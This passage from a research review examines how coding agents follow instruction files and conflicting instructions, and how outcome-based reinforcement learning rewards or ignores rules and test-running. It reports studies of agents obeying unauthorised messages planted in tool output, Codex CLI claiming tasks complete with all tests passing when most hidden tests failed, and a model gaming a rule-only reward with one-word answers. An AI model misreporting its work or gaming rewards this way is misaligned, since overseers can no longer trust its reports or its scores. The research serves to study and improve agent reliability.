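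Models still follow the ranking unevenly. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's task over instructions in tool output in 69.6%. In the second kind of conflict, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. Strengthening the system's rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance despite direct conflicting requests from 78.3% to 93.2%.

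### Project files against requests and system prompts

Ding and colleagues kept conflicting instructions out of their main benchmark and built a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one conflicting pair. A language model judged which of the two instructions the agent had followed.

| Conflict | Result across eight models |
|---|---|
| System prompt against project file | The system prompt won 61–94% of the time |
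| Request against project file | The request won 67–96% of the time |
| Request against system prompt | The request won 40–64% of the time |

Every model followed the project file less often than either competing source. The samples are small, though. Nearly all the percentages in the first row are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests about 18 verdicts per model and perhaps six different conflicts.

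In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the project file, the request and the system prompt tied for first place, ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions. Huang and colleagues ran each conflict both ways round, so that each source carried each instruction equally often. Without this swap, a source can appear weak only because it carried the instruction that agents were less inclined to follow. Ding and colleagues don't mention such a swap when they describe how they built their set. The pilot, however, covered few conflicts, and its pooled order held exactly in only six of the nine models. The request probably has some advantage over the file, but its size is uncertain.

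### The file against the code

Agents follow instruction files much more reliably when the conflict is with existing code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. In one project, for example, the file required `print()` for status messages while every module used Python's logging library. The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five such conflicts, and the request didn't mention conventions. Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol on each project, twice with an extra sentence in the developer's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

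Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, and in those runs 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. Codex CLI also converted existing code to the file's conventions in 20 runs, and after 17 of these the project's original tests no longer passed.

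The agents usually obeyed the file even when it went against their habits. For each kind of convention, the rules required one option about as often as its opposite, so roughly half of them must have opposed what the agent would otherwise have preferred. Even if all 71 choices that didn't match the file fell in that half, the agents followed about 80% of those rules.

The extra sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to report each conflict. With this sentence added, 91.4% of choices matched the code, Codex CLI stopped rewriting old modules, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

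Xu and Wu attribute the file's dominance to the hierarchy, because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Only the file contained orders, so an agent that follows every explicit order, whatever its rank, would behave the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the same orders in a document that the agent has to open with a tool.

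Code may also be a weak guide for agents when no instruction contradicts it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) summarise an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in 0% when the standard prescribed a worse practice.

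Following the file isn't necessarily a mistake either. A rule that contradicts the code may be left over from an earlier version, or it may be a new convention the team wants in all future code. Xu and Wu treat the file as outdated by design, but they didn't tell the agents that. Their sentence would cause the opposite problem in a project that is changing its conventions, because agents would keep copying the old code.

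### Outdated lines in real projects

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three outdated lines that maintainers of real projects had left in their instruction files. They gave Claude Code 22 bugs to fix with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. Two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, made 732 runs in total. These are the results with the outdated lines in place:

| What the line gave | How the task related to it | Runs that used the old path |
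|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | Every fix needed those tests | 78 of 80 |
| A procedure naming a code folder | The bugs were in code that had moved from there | 55 of 80 |
| The location of one file | The bugs were nearby, but no task needed the file | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a line when the task led them to what the line described. With the second line, this pattern appeared within a single project. When the bug report described only the general area of the fault, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, they went there in 16 of 40. Sonnet 5.5 accounted for 12 of those 16 runs, searching the old folder even though the report named the correct module. The two kinds of report came with different bugs, which may explain part of the gap.

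The test command also shows how an agent can follow an instruction without achieving its purpose. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. But the agents passed its output through another command to shorten it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with this line, the first check of the fix ran no tests. A script that only looked for the documented command in the trajectory would count the instruction as followed.

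Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, usually within a few calls, and fixed the bug in nearly every run. They told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of those 133 runs, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Nobody had asked them to maintain the documentation, but the next agent would read the same wrong line.

In both studies, agents obeyed lines that told them how to do something the task already required at very high rates, so they clearly don't neglect instruction files in general. Many of the rules they neglected in earlier experiments were not of this kind.

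### Two rules in the same file

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) accidentally found a conflict between two rules. The experiment was meant to test whether a 278-word rules file improves an agent's code and keeps the agent within set boundaries. Four agents worked on small web applications, each with a three-step task. Dhuri wrote hidden tests from the task descriptions before the first run.

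One line of the file required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Another required any handler (code that answers a request) that can be retried to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, a customer who presses "pay" twice is charged once. To achieve this, the handler had to require a unique key from the caller. The line gave webhooks (automatic notifications between programs) and payment calls as examples. The tasks didn't mention such keys, and the hidden tests never sent one.

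Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode did what the task described, and their scores with and without the file differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI added the key requirement to routes (the addresses where an application accepts requests) that the task hadn't singled out, and its average on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. With a neutral file of about the same length it scored 100%, so the content of the rules caused the fall.

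Codex CLI's reading was reasonable, because a third line required agents to resolve ambiguity with "the strictest reading consistent with the task". A maintainer who wanted keys everywhere would say that Codex CLI was the only one of the four agents to obey. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the rule, and Dhuri says the line could be better written.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed. It was right about the tests it had run but wrong about the task as Dhuri understood it. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, because later steps inherited the decision made in the first. Each combination of agent, repository and file ran only once, so the experiment shows that agents can resolve the same conflict differently, but not how often Codex CLI would choose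 this reading again.

### A message that arrives during the work

An agent may also come across new instructions while it works, such as in an email or a comment on a bug report. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this with office-type tasks in simulated apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen. The agent then finds an email from a contact named Michael telling it to use a different one. Michael has no authority to change the task.

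Sixteen models took part. In runs that contained several kinds of trap at once, agents that had read a message from an unauthorised person, like Michael's, obeyed it 46.2% of the time. They obeyed injected text, which asked for an action unrelated to the task, 19.5% of the time. When the unauthorised person's message was the only trap, agents failed 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise completed, compared with 9.7% for injected text.

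More capable models lost more tasks to these messages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 73.3%. Stronger agents found and read more of the planted text, which probably explains some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception, as it solved 90.8% of the tasks without traps and still solved 66.7% when they contained an unauthorised change.

Both kinds of text reached the model as tool output, the lowest rank in the hierarchy, so rank can't explain why agents obeyed one more than twice as often as the other. Michael's email looks like a correction to the current task. The experiment may have strengthened that impression. In 195 of 206 scenarios, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which an agent could take as a hint that they contained updates. The rates may therefore be higher than in ordinary use, and they may not carry over to coding. For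 the date library, the equivalent would be a stranger's comment on the leap-day bug suggesting that the agent change the old test, which would break rule 4.

### Source, recency, specificity and closeness to the task

An instruction's source affects whether it prevails, since system prompts usually override project files and user requests. But source can't determine which instruction prevails when two lines of the same file conflict, as in Dhuri's experiment, or when a file conflicts with a request that has the same role.

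Recency explains less about which instruction agents follow. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, the user's request was the latest text but only tied for first. Xu and Wu's sentence is a clearer counterexample. It was in the developer's personal file, which comes before the project's, so the agent received it before the rules it overrode. Corrections that arrived after the work was finished also did not get agents to withdraw most of their banned contributions. Only the results for unauthorised messages fit a preference for later text, and other explanations fit them equally well.

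A rule about which side should prevail is more dependable when it names the specific conflict. Xu and Wu's sentence had the same role as the project's rules and came earlier. Its advantage was that it directly addressed conflicts between documentation and code. Dhuri's file contained a general tie-breaking rule, and the agents still disagreed.

Agents may follow an instruction more often when it is closer to the task, an explanation that fits the widest range of results. They used outdated lines that came up in making a fix and ignored one that didn't. They accepted a stranger's change to the task more often than a stranger's unrelated demand. McCauley and colleagues found a similar pattern in rules from the system prompt. Models obeyed a ban less often when it ruled out more of the requested work, even though the ban outranked the request. They obeyed a ban on one tool in 89.5% of cases,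 a ban on all but certain tools in 70.4%, and a ban on every tool in 53.2%.

However, "closeness" is loosely defined, and it is easy to use as an explanation once we know what the agent followed. The nearest thing to a direct test is Mehtiyev and colleagues' comparison of vague and precise bug reports, but the bugs differed too. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same bug with both kinds of report and leave the instruction file unchanged.

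## What training on task completion rewards and ignores

Agents seem to follow instructions more reliably the more closely those instructions relate to the task, possibly because of how they are trained. AI companies train coding models partly by having them attempt software tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass a set of tests. Tests can check whether `parse_date` accepts 29 February but not whether the pull request disclosed the use of AI, so a reward based on tests alone is the same with or without the disclosure.

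### How a test result changes the model

In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, only the end result counts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts one task several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a coding stage with 64 attempts per task, each up to 200 turns long.
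2. The trainer runs tests on the code from each attempt and records a score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For bug fixes, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, plus tests that should keep passing.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score. The common version then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
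4. The trainer adjusts the model so that what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and what it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

For attempt i with reward Rᵢ, group mean R̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, this one number, the advantage, applies to every token of the attempt. When an attempt passes, the update encourages the corrected leap-year code and the wording of the commit message equally. Training affects the two differently only over many attempts, because a well-formed commit message appears about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates encouraging and discouraging it cancel out. If all attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

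*CodeMidas* (2026), for example, uses GRPO with rewards from running generated tests, and no second model judges the agent's work.

### The reward gap

Suppose an agent sometimes keeps a rule and sometimes breaks it when it attempts the same task. What training does to the rule depends on a single quantity, the reward gap:

G = P(pass if kept) − P(pass if broken) − c

Here c is whatever the trainer charges for the extra length of keeping the rule, and it is zero if length is free. If a share s of the attempts keep the rule, the group's mean reward is P(pass if broken) + sG. Before the division by σ, the average advantage is therefore (1 − s)G for attempts that keep the rule and −sG for attempts that break it. The sign of G sorts instructions into three classes:

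- If G is positive, the instruction is rewarded, and training makes agents keep it more often.
- If G is zero, the instruction is outcome-neutral, and training has no consistent effect on it.
- If G is negative, the instruction is opposed, and training makes agents break it more often.

The rules of the date library, together with a ban on AI-written code, would fall into these classes:

| Instruction | Effect of keeping it on the score | Class |
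|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Helps if a failure leads to a repair; otherwise only adds length | Rewarded or opposed |
| 2. `fix:` prefix | None | Neutral |
| 3. Disclose AI use | None | Neutral |
| 4. Leave old tests alone | Costs a pass if the trainer scores with the agent's edited tests | Opposed or neutral |
| 5. Ask about dependencies | Ends the attempt if nobody answers | Opposed when the agent wants a package |
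| Ban on AI-written code | Leaves nothing to test | Opposed |

The effect of training on rule 4 depends on which tests the trainer uses to score the attempt. If it uses its own copy, editing the visible tests doesn't help the agent. The MiniMax team also accepts a bug-fixing task only if the reference solution passes the tests, which would exclude the mistaken leap-day test. Under those conditions, following rule 4 doesn't affect the score. Under a ban, an agent that refuses gives up its chance of passing and avoids only the length penalty, which fits the near-zero refusal rates in RepoComplianceBench.

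A model may still follow a neutral instruction, because it has usually learned to follow instructions in earlier training, and an outcome reward leaves that habit roughly unchanged. In a single group of attempts, chance can strengthen or weaken the habit. If four of eight attempts pass and four follow a neutral rule, then in nearly half of all cases (34 of 70) the passes are split unevenly between attempts that followed the rule and attempts that broke it. These effects cancel out over many groups.

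How quickly agents learn a rule also depends on how often they already keep it. In a simple model with one adjustable number θ, the share of runs that keep the rule is s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If keeping the rule raises the expected reward by G, the overall expected reward rises with θ at a rate of s(1 − s)G. That rate is 0.25G for a rule agents keep half the time, but about 0.01G, or one twenty-fifth as much, for a rule they keep 1% of the time. Agents can therefore fail to learn a helpful rule because they hardly ever try it.

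This applies directly only to rules that appear in the training tasks. If no training task includes a ban, training never penalises the agent for refusing a task because of one. The agent instead learns that tasks end in a patch, and it may apply that lesson to projects where the right result is no patch. This transfer is an inference about generalisation that the formula can't establish.

### Eight attempts at one task

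An invented example illustrates the size of the signal. A model makes eight attempts at the leap-day bug, keeping some rule in four and breaking it in the other four. If three of the attempts that keep the rule pass and one of those that break it does, the mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass then has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the attempts that keep the rule have an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5.

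| Keepers that pass | Breakers that pass | Charge for keeping the rule | Keepers' mean advantage | The same without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −0.05 |

In the last row, all eight attempts pass, but keeping the rule lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.9 because it makes the run longer. Each reward differs from the mean by only 0.05, but the standard deviation is also 0.05, so dividing by it scales each difference up to 1. The resulting push against the rule is twice as strong as the push for it in the first row, where keeping the rule tripled the number of passes. Without the division, it would be a fifth as strong.

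Lowering the penalty wouldn't help. *APR* (2026) derives, for reasoning models, that the coefficient on length cancels out of the normalised advantage when every answer in a group is correct. A penalty of 0.001 would still give the runs that kept the instruction an advantage of −1. This would change only if the penalty were so small that the constant trainers add to σ to avoid dividing by zero dominated the denominator.

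Cursor, which makes a code editor, leaves out the division for this reason. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted" when all attempts are equally correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. This also removes the problem in the last row.

Neither change removes the length penalty from groups with mixed results. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when 15 of a group's 16 answers are correct, correct answers that are longer than average can still get a negative advantage. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the score, this happens to any correct answer whose penalty exceeds the group's average by more than one sixteenth of a point.

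### Charges for length in practice

Companies have reasons to discourage long runs. In Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, the company says that a checkpoint of its coding model showed overthinking and "excessive self-verification". Cursor subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x combines the number of turns and tool calls with the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool output and final message. The curve's slope is (1 + kx)^(−q), where the constants k and q set its shape, so each further step adds less to the penalty than the one before. With q = 0.5, for example, the slope has halved when kx reaches 3. Running `make test` would therefore add more to the penalty in a two-minute fix than at the end of a long job. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy requests and think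 longer on hard ones.

MiniMax instead rewards its M2 models for finishing quickly relative to a reference time. It added this term to encourage the models to run tools in parallel, but the term also lowers the reward when they run a slow test suite, even if the code passes.

Standard GRPO can also favour length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO averages the update over the length of each response, so each token of a long failed attempt gets a smaller penalty than a token of a short one. Cursor removed that averaging too. Whether a given recipe makes agents terser or wordier therefore depends on several terms, and only an instruction that takes noticeable extra work is likely to be affected. The `fix:` prefix adds a few characters, and almost any other difference between two attempts would outweigh that.

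### Penalties for what happens along the way

If outcome rewards don't depend on whether an agent follows neutral rules, adding a reward for conduct should be able to teach those rules. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this with agents that must follow rules such as not phoning outside business hours. An agent can settle a billing dispute while breaking this rule. Li and Shi used simulated tasks and existing benchmarks because live phone calls are too expensive for repeated experiments.

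They write the reward of an attempt as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ scores conduct during the run and β is a weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When all attempts pass or all fail, O is constant, so the first and last terms are zero and only β²Var(Φ) remains. Everything the model learns from such a group therefore comes from conduct. In the last row of the eight-attempt example, the length penalty serves as Φ. Li and Shi want groups like these to provide a useful training signal.

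Li and Shi's first tasks simulated system administration and customer service. The rules were to check a precondition before acting, not to repeat a request that someone had just refused, and to read something before changing it. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every episode. Li and Shi then added a program that checked every action, penalised the tokens of any action that broke a rule and gave credit for the compliant action. Nearly all episodes then had no violations, and task success stayed high. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

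The penalty was not enough by itself. Li and Shi also added a few scripted examples of good behaviour to the training and phased out the extra rewards once the agents complied. When they left out the credit and the scripted examples, the agents no longer reliably both succeeded and complied.

They ran a harder test on TerminalBench, where agents work through real shell commands and a program can flag destructive ones, such as deleting a whole folder. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters over five training runs:

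| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6 even though the agents became more active. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would have to solve fewer tasks to follow the rules. It also doesn't compare either kind of training with an untrained model, so the 3.71 violations show that outcome training left bad habits in place but don't show that it created them.

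Training on a penalty alone can make a model worse. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems and penalised it for each faulty step, without rewarding it for finishing a proof. In all three runs, the success rate fell to about zero, because the surest way to avoid faulty steps is to attempt none. When they added credit for progress to the penalty, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached a 100% success rate. Similarly, an agent that gave up at once would break none of the date library's five rules.

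Keeping the outcome reward doesn't always prevent this. On an airline customer service benchmark, generic rules about the order of actions led the agent to avoid risky calls, and training collapsed within a few rounds. With rules taken from the airline's own policy that a program could check, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35, but with the outcome reward alone it rose from 0.09 to 0.50. So penalizing an agent for breaking relevant rules can still make it learn the task more slowly.

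Another experiment shows why an agent can fail to learn a rule even when following it is rewarded. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access list and request permission. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing, so the agent could pass only by following the rule. The untrained model never read the access list, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method based only on rewards ended with a 0% success rate. One scripted demonstration was enough to raise the rate to 100%. In the earlier formula, G was large but s was zero.

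Li and Shi also had an 8-billion-parameter model work on real software bugs, almost none of which it could fix. With the outcome reward alone, its behaviour did not noticeably change, as the formula predicts for groups in which every attempt fails. Adding a reward for running tests and making edits raised the number of test runs per episode to 7.6 in one training run and 12.9 in another, but the model fixed no more bugs. Much of that increase is in behaviour that was rewarded directly, but repeated errors and untested edits also became less common.

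These experiments taught agents a fixed set of rules. An agent that learns to read every file before changing it has acquired a habit, but it may not have become better at obeying a new rule in AGENTS.md.

Many rules in such files are also hard for a program to check, so a language model has to score compliance. Li and Shi tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own conduct. It caught every violation but also flagged innocent actions about 6% of the time. Agents penalized by this judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents penalized by a program that applied the same rules. Li and Shi call the program decisive in every run, but agents penalized by it had a task success of 0.33 ± 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. A larger, independent judge might do better than the small model, but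 Li and Shi did not test one.

### Rewarding only the rules

The opposite extreme is to reward a model only for following instructions. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of such training on writing tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on repeated words. An answer scored 1 if it met every constraint and almost nothing otherwise, regardless of what it said about the subject.

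The model learned to get perfect scores without answering the prompts. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full score.

Scores rose on tests that check similar constraints, by 16 points on one of them, but fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points on two broader tests of instruction-following. Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model with a reward that also covered what each section of a document had to contain. Answers stayed between 389 and about 534 words, and scores on the broader tests rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points. Those differences are too small to show that the second reward made the model better at following instructions in general. But the second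 reward clearly prevented the collapse, including in a version whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's.

IFTrain had already added a general quality score to the reward to address part of this problem, but the comparison run left it out. The finding therefore concerns rule checks used alone. It suggests that trainers who want coding agents to follow project rules must also keep rewarding working code, as the theorem-proving experiment also suggested.

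### What laboratories say they reward

The reward gap explains neglect only to the extent that training rewards passing tests and not following instructions. Some laboratories say they aim to reward both. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train GPT-5-Codex to match human style, "adhere precisely to instructions" and run tests repeatedly until they pass. When it announced the model, OpenAI said the model "adheres better to AGENTS.md" instructions. OpenAI gives a goal and a result here, but doesn't explain how it scored adherence or how much weight adherence had in training.

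Cursor rewards coding style and good communication as well as correct code, and it penalises poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It adds rewards when it notices bad habits during training, such as when the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor also measures how well the model follows system prompts, requests, rules and skills, but it lists this among its evaluations rather than its rewards. Evaluation results can lead a company to add a reward, but they don't change the model by themselves.

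The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with three layers. The first, passing all the tests, carries the most weight. The second penalises inefficient, abnormal or non-standard behaviour whether or not the attempt succeeds, and the third gives some credit to failed attempts. The developers also stopped comparing whole attempts within a group, partly because one score per attempt is too coarse. They instead train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point, so they can penalise a single bad tool call. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to score coding agents on four criteria, including how well they follow the prescribed workflow.

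In January 2026, MiniMax argued for breaking instructions into checklists and using these as a training reward, but presented this as a direction for future research. Its May report on the M2 models describes rewards for how a model behaves during a run, but none of the examples depends on a project's own rules. They are penalties for mixing languages and for badly formatted tool calls, and a reward for well-structured reasoning.

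MiniMax also taught its model good practice before reinforcement learning. For building whole applications, it collected example runs in which detailed prompts told the model to write a specification, keep a to-do list and test its work. It then removed parts of those prompts from the training data so that the model would do these things unprompted. Such training can raise compliance with an instruction to test while lowering the instruction's lift, because the agent would have tested anyway.

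Most of these rewards concern general standards of conduct, which can't teach an agent to follow a particular project's rules. Projects disagree about crediting AI, so a reward that always favored or always penalized credit would train agents to break some projects' rules. An agent could learn to consult the file only if its training tasks came with different and sometimes opposite rules, each with its own check. MiniMax's proposed checklists would do this.

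Common ways of improving training data may make agents worse at following standing instructions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) recommends removing tasks whose tests don't faithfully represent the instructions. This makes the reward more accurate, but it could also remove tasks with instructions that tests don't cover, such as a required commit format, unless the trainer adds a check for those instructions.

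Even a modest reward for following instructions would change the predictions. If a trainer adds a bonus b for keeping a rule, the gap becomes

G = P(pass if kept) − P(pass if broken) − c + b

If b is greater than c, training rewards the agent for following a neutral rule such as disclosure. For a ban, ignoring length, b would have to exceed the agent's chance of passing the tests if it broke the ban. On a simple bug that the agent would fix nine times in ten, the bonus for refusing would have to exceed 0.9 of the reward for passing. A small bonus would therefore produce agents that usually disclose when they see the rule but almost never refuse, which resembles what three of the four agents in RepoComplianceBench did when AGENTS.md quoted the rule. Outcome rewards alone could produce the same pattern in a model that had already learned to follow instructions, because they would discourage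 refusal without affecting disclosure. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how laboratories weight these rewards, or train the same model with and without the bonus and test it on rules it had never seen.

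## Does this training teach agents to skip verification?

When a trainer rewards only the result of its own tests, an agent gets no direct credit for verification, such as running `make test` to check work it has already done. But verification can still raise the agent's reward by catching a fault in time to fix it, and researchers who compared the same model before and after training have mostly found more checking afterwards. Trained agents often verify badly, usually because their checks are weak or because they disregard the results.

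### When a check pays off

Suppose the agent working on the date library has written its fix and is about to finish. Let q be the chance that the code is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the fault, and r the chance that the agent would then repair it. Running the check raises the chance of passing by qdr, so if c is the charge for the extra length, the reward gap for checking is

G = qdr − c

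Training should encourage the check if qdr is larger than c and discourage it if c is larger. (The formula leaves out false alarms, which can lead an agent to break working code.)

"Skipping verification" can mean three failures, each with a different effect in the formula. An agent that doesn't check incurs no length penalty for checking and gets no benefit from it. If it checks weakly, d is small, and even a modest length penalty can outweigh the benefit. If it checks but ignores the result, r is zero and the check only adds length.

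A project's existing tests may often be a weak check on an agent's work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts that a model made on the coding benchmark DeepSWE before training. In 84% of them, every benchmark test of existing behaviour still passed, so rerunning those tests at the end would have revealed a fault in only 16%. The 16% figure probably understates the tests' value, because the agent may already have used such tests to catch and repair other faults.

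For example, if the old tests reveal 16% of faults (d = 0.16) and q and r are both 0.5, running the old tests raises the chance of passing by 4 percentage points. A new test that reveals 60% of faults raises it by 15 points. With a length penalty equivalent to 5 points, training would discourage running the old tests and encourage writing the new one.

The trainer's tests also don't evaluate the agent's final message. "All tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not the agent ran them, so an outcome reward neither teaches the agent to make false claims nor trains it out of them. The incentive would be worse if a judge model scored the message without access to the trajectory, because the agent could then score as well by claiming to have checked its work as by checking it.

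### The same model before and after training

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training in which an attempt earned a reward only if every hidden test passed. Some of those tests covered behaviour that the repository's own tests did not. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, the share of attempts in which the model ran tests after its last code change rose from 83.9% to 91.9%, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 10.2 points for the increase. The share in which it created its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%. On DeepSWE, the model already created such files in most attempts, so there was little room for a similar rise.

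One task from that study shows how training could favour better checks. The model had to make the chat program Element Web read its login settings from a new, stable key. Before training, it used a name that still pointed to the old key. It ran the existing tests, the type checker and the linters, and reported the change as verified, but none of these checks tested the new setting. After training, the model wrote the same faulty lookup, then added a temporary test that supplied the stable key. In the formula, this replaces a check with a low d with one that has a higher d.

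*CodeMidas*, which also rewards passing tests, reports a similar change. Late in training, agents ran a wider variety of checking commands after their last edit than they had early on, although the change varied between benchmarks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) used a program to scan 420 trajectories from each end of a training run:

| Behaviour | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
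| Read back a file it had edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solved the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

The agents checked more, but they became only slightly better at recovering from a failed command. If the same is true of failed checks, training did more to make agents look for faults than to improve how they respond to them.

Shorter runs don't necessarily contain fewer checks either. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, training cut the median run on DeepSWE from 150 steps to 98, yet the trained model more often tested what the task required rather than what it had written. The second finding comes from reading trajectories only on tasks that the trained model alone solved, which will make its habits look better than they are overall.

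These comparisons contradict the simple claim that rewarding completion makes agents stop checking. Both models whose test runs were counted already ran tests in about 84% or 85% of attempts at the start, so the comparisons don't show what happens to a model with no habit of testing. The counts also cover test runs in general, so they don't show whether agents became more likely to run a check because a project's rules require it.

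The details of training evidently matter too. OpenAI presumably trained both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 to complete coding tasks, but in the same harness, GPT-5.3-Codex ran a project's required checks in 4% of unaided runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 92%.

A trainer can also reward verification directly. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a model to write tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct fix. Reinforcement learning raised the share of such tests by 22.6 points, to 62.2%, but only after the model had learned from example trajectories. Without them, its reward stayed low and unsteady, as we would expect for a behaviour the model rarely produces on its own.

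### Learning to check steps from a verdict alone

The clearest evidence that an outcome reward can strengthen checking comes from models that judge other models' work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about a solution, label each step right or wrong, and then predict whether the final result was right. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

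The step labels improved anyway. ProcessBench asks a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. After training on about 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score on this benchmark from 60.3 to 85.2. The gains were smaller when models had to find the first error in an agent's trajectory. Three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, but one of them got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

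Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound. Y stands for which steps are right, D for whether the result is right, R for what the model has encoded before it starts reasoning, Z for its written reasoning and Pₑ for the error rate of its verdicts:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the result before any reasoning, the second is the uncertainty left by mistaken verdicts, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known.

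Suppose the result has two equally likely outcomes before the model reasons (1 bit of uncertainty), the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing every step settles the result (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing every step still left 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the result, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

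An agent can recover from a wrong move, so its final result depends less on each step being correct than a proof's does. This may explain the smaller gains on agent tasks. A judge's only job is to check, so the experiment shows that rewarding correct verdicts can improve the quality of checking, but not that a coding agent will choose to run a check.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a less favourable pattern. As models learned to solve particular kinds of task through reinforcement learning, they tended to get better at judging final answers but could get worse at judging whole chains of reasoning. Among the models trained on a single kind of task, the one trained to use tools over many turns, which most resembles a coding agent, was the best at judging whole chains.

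### Skipped and ignored checks in office work

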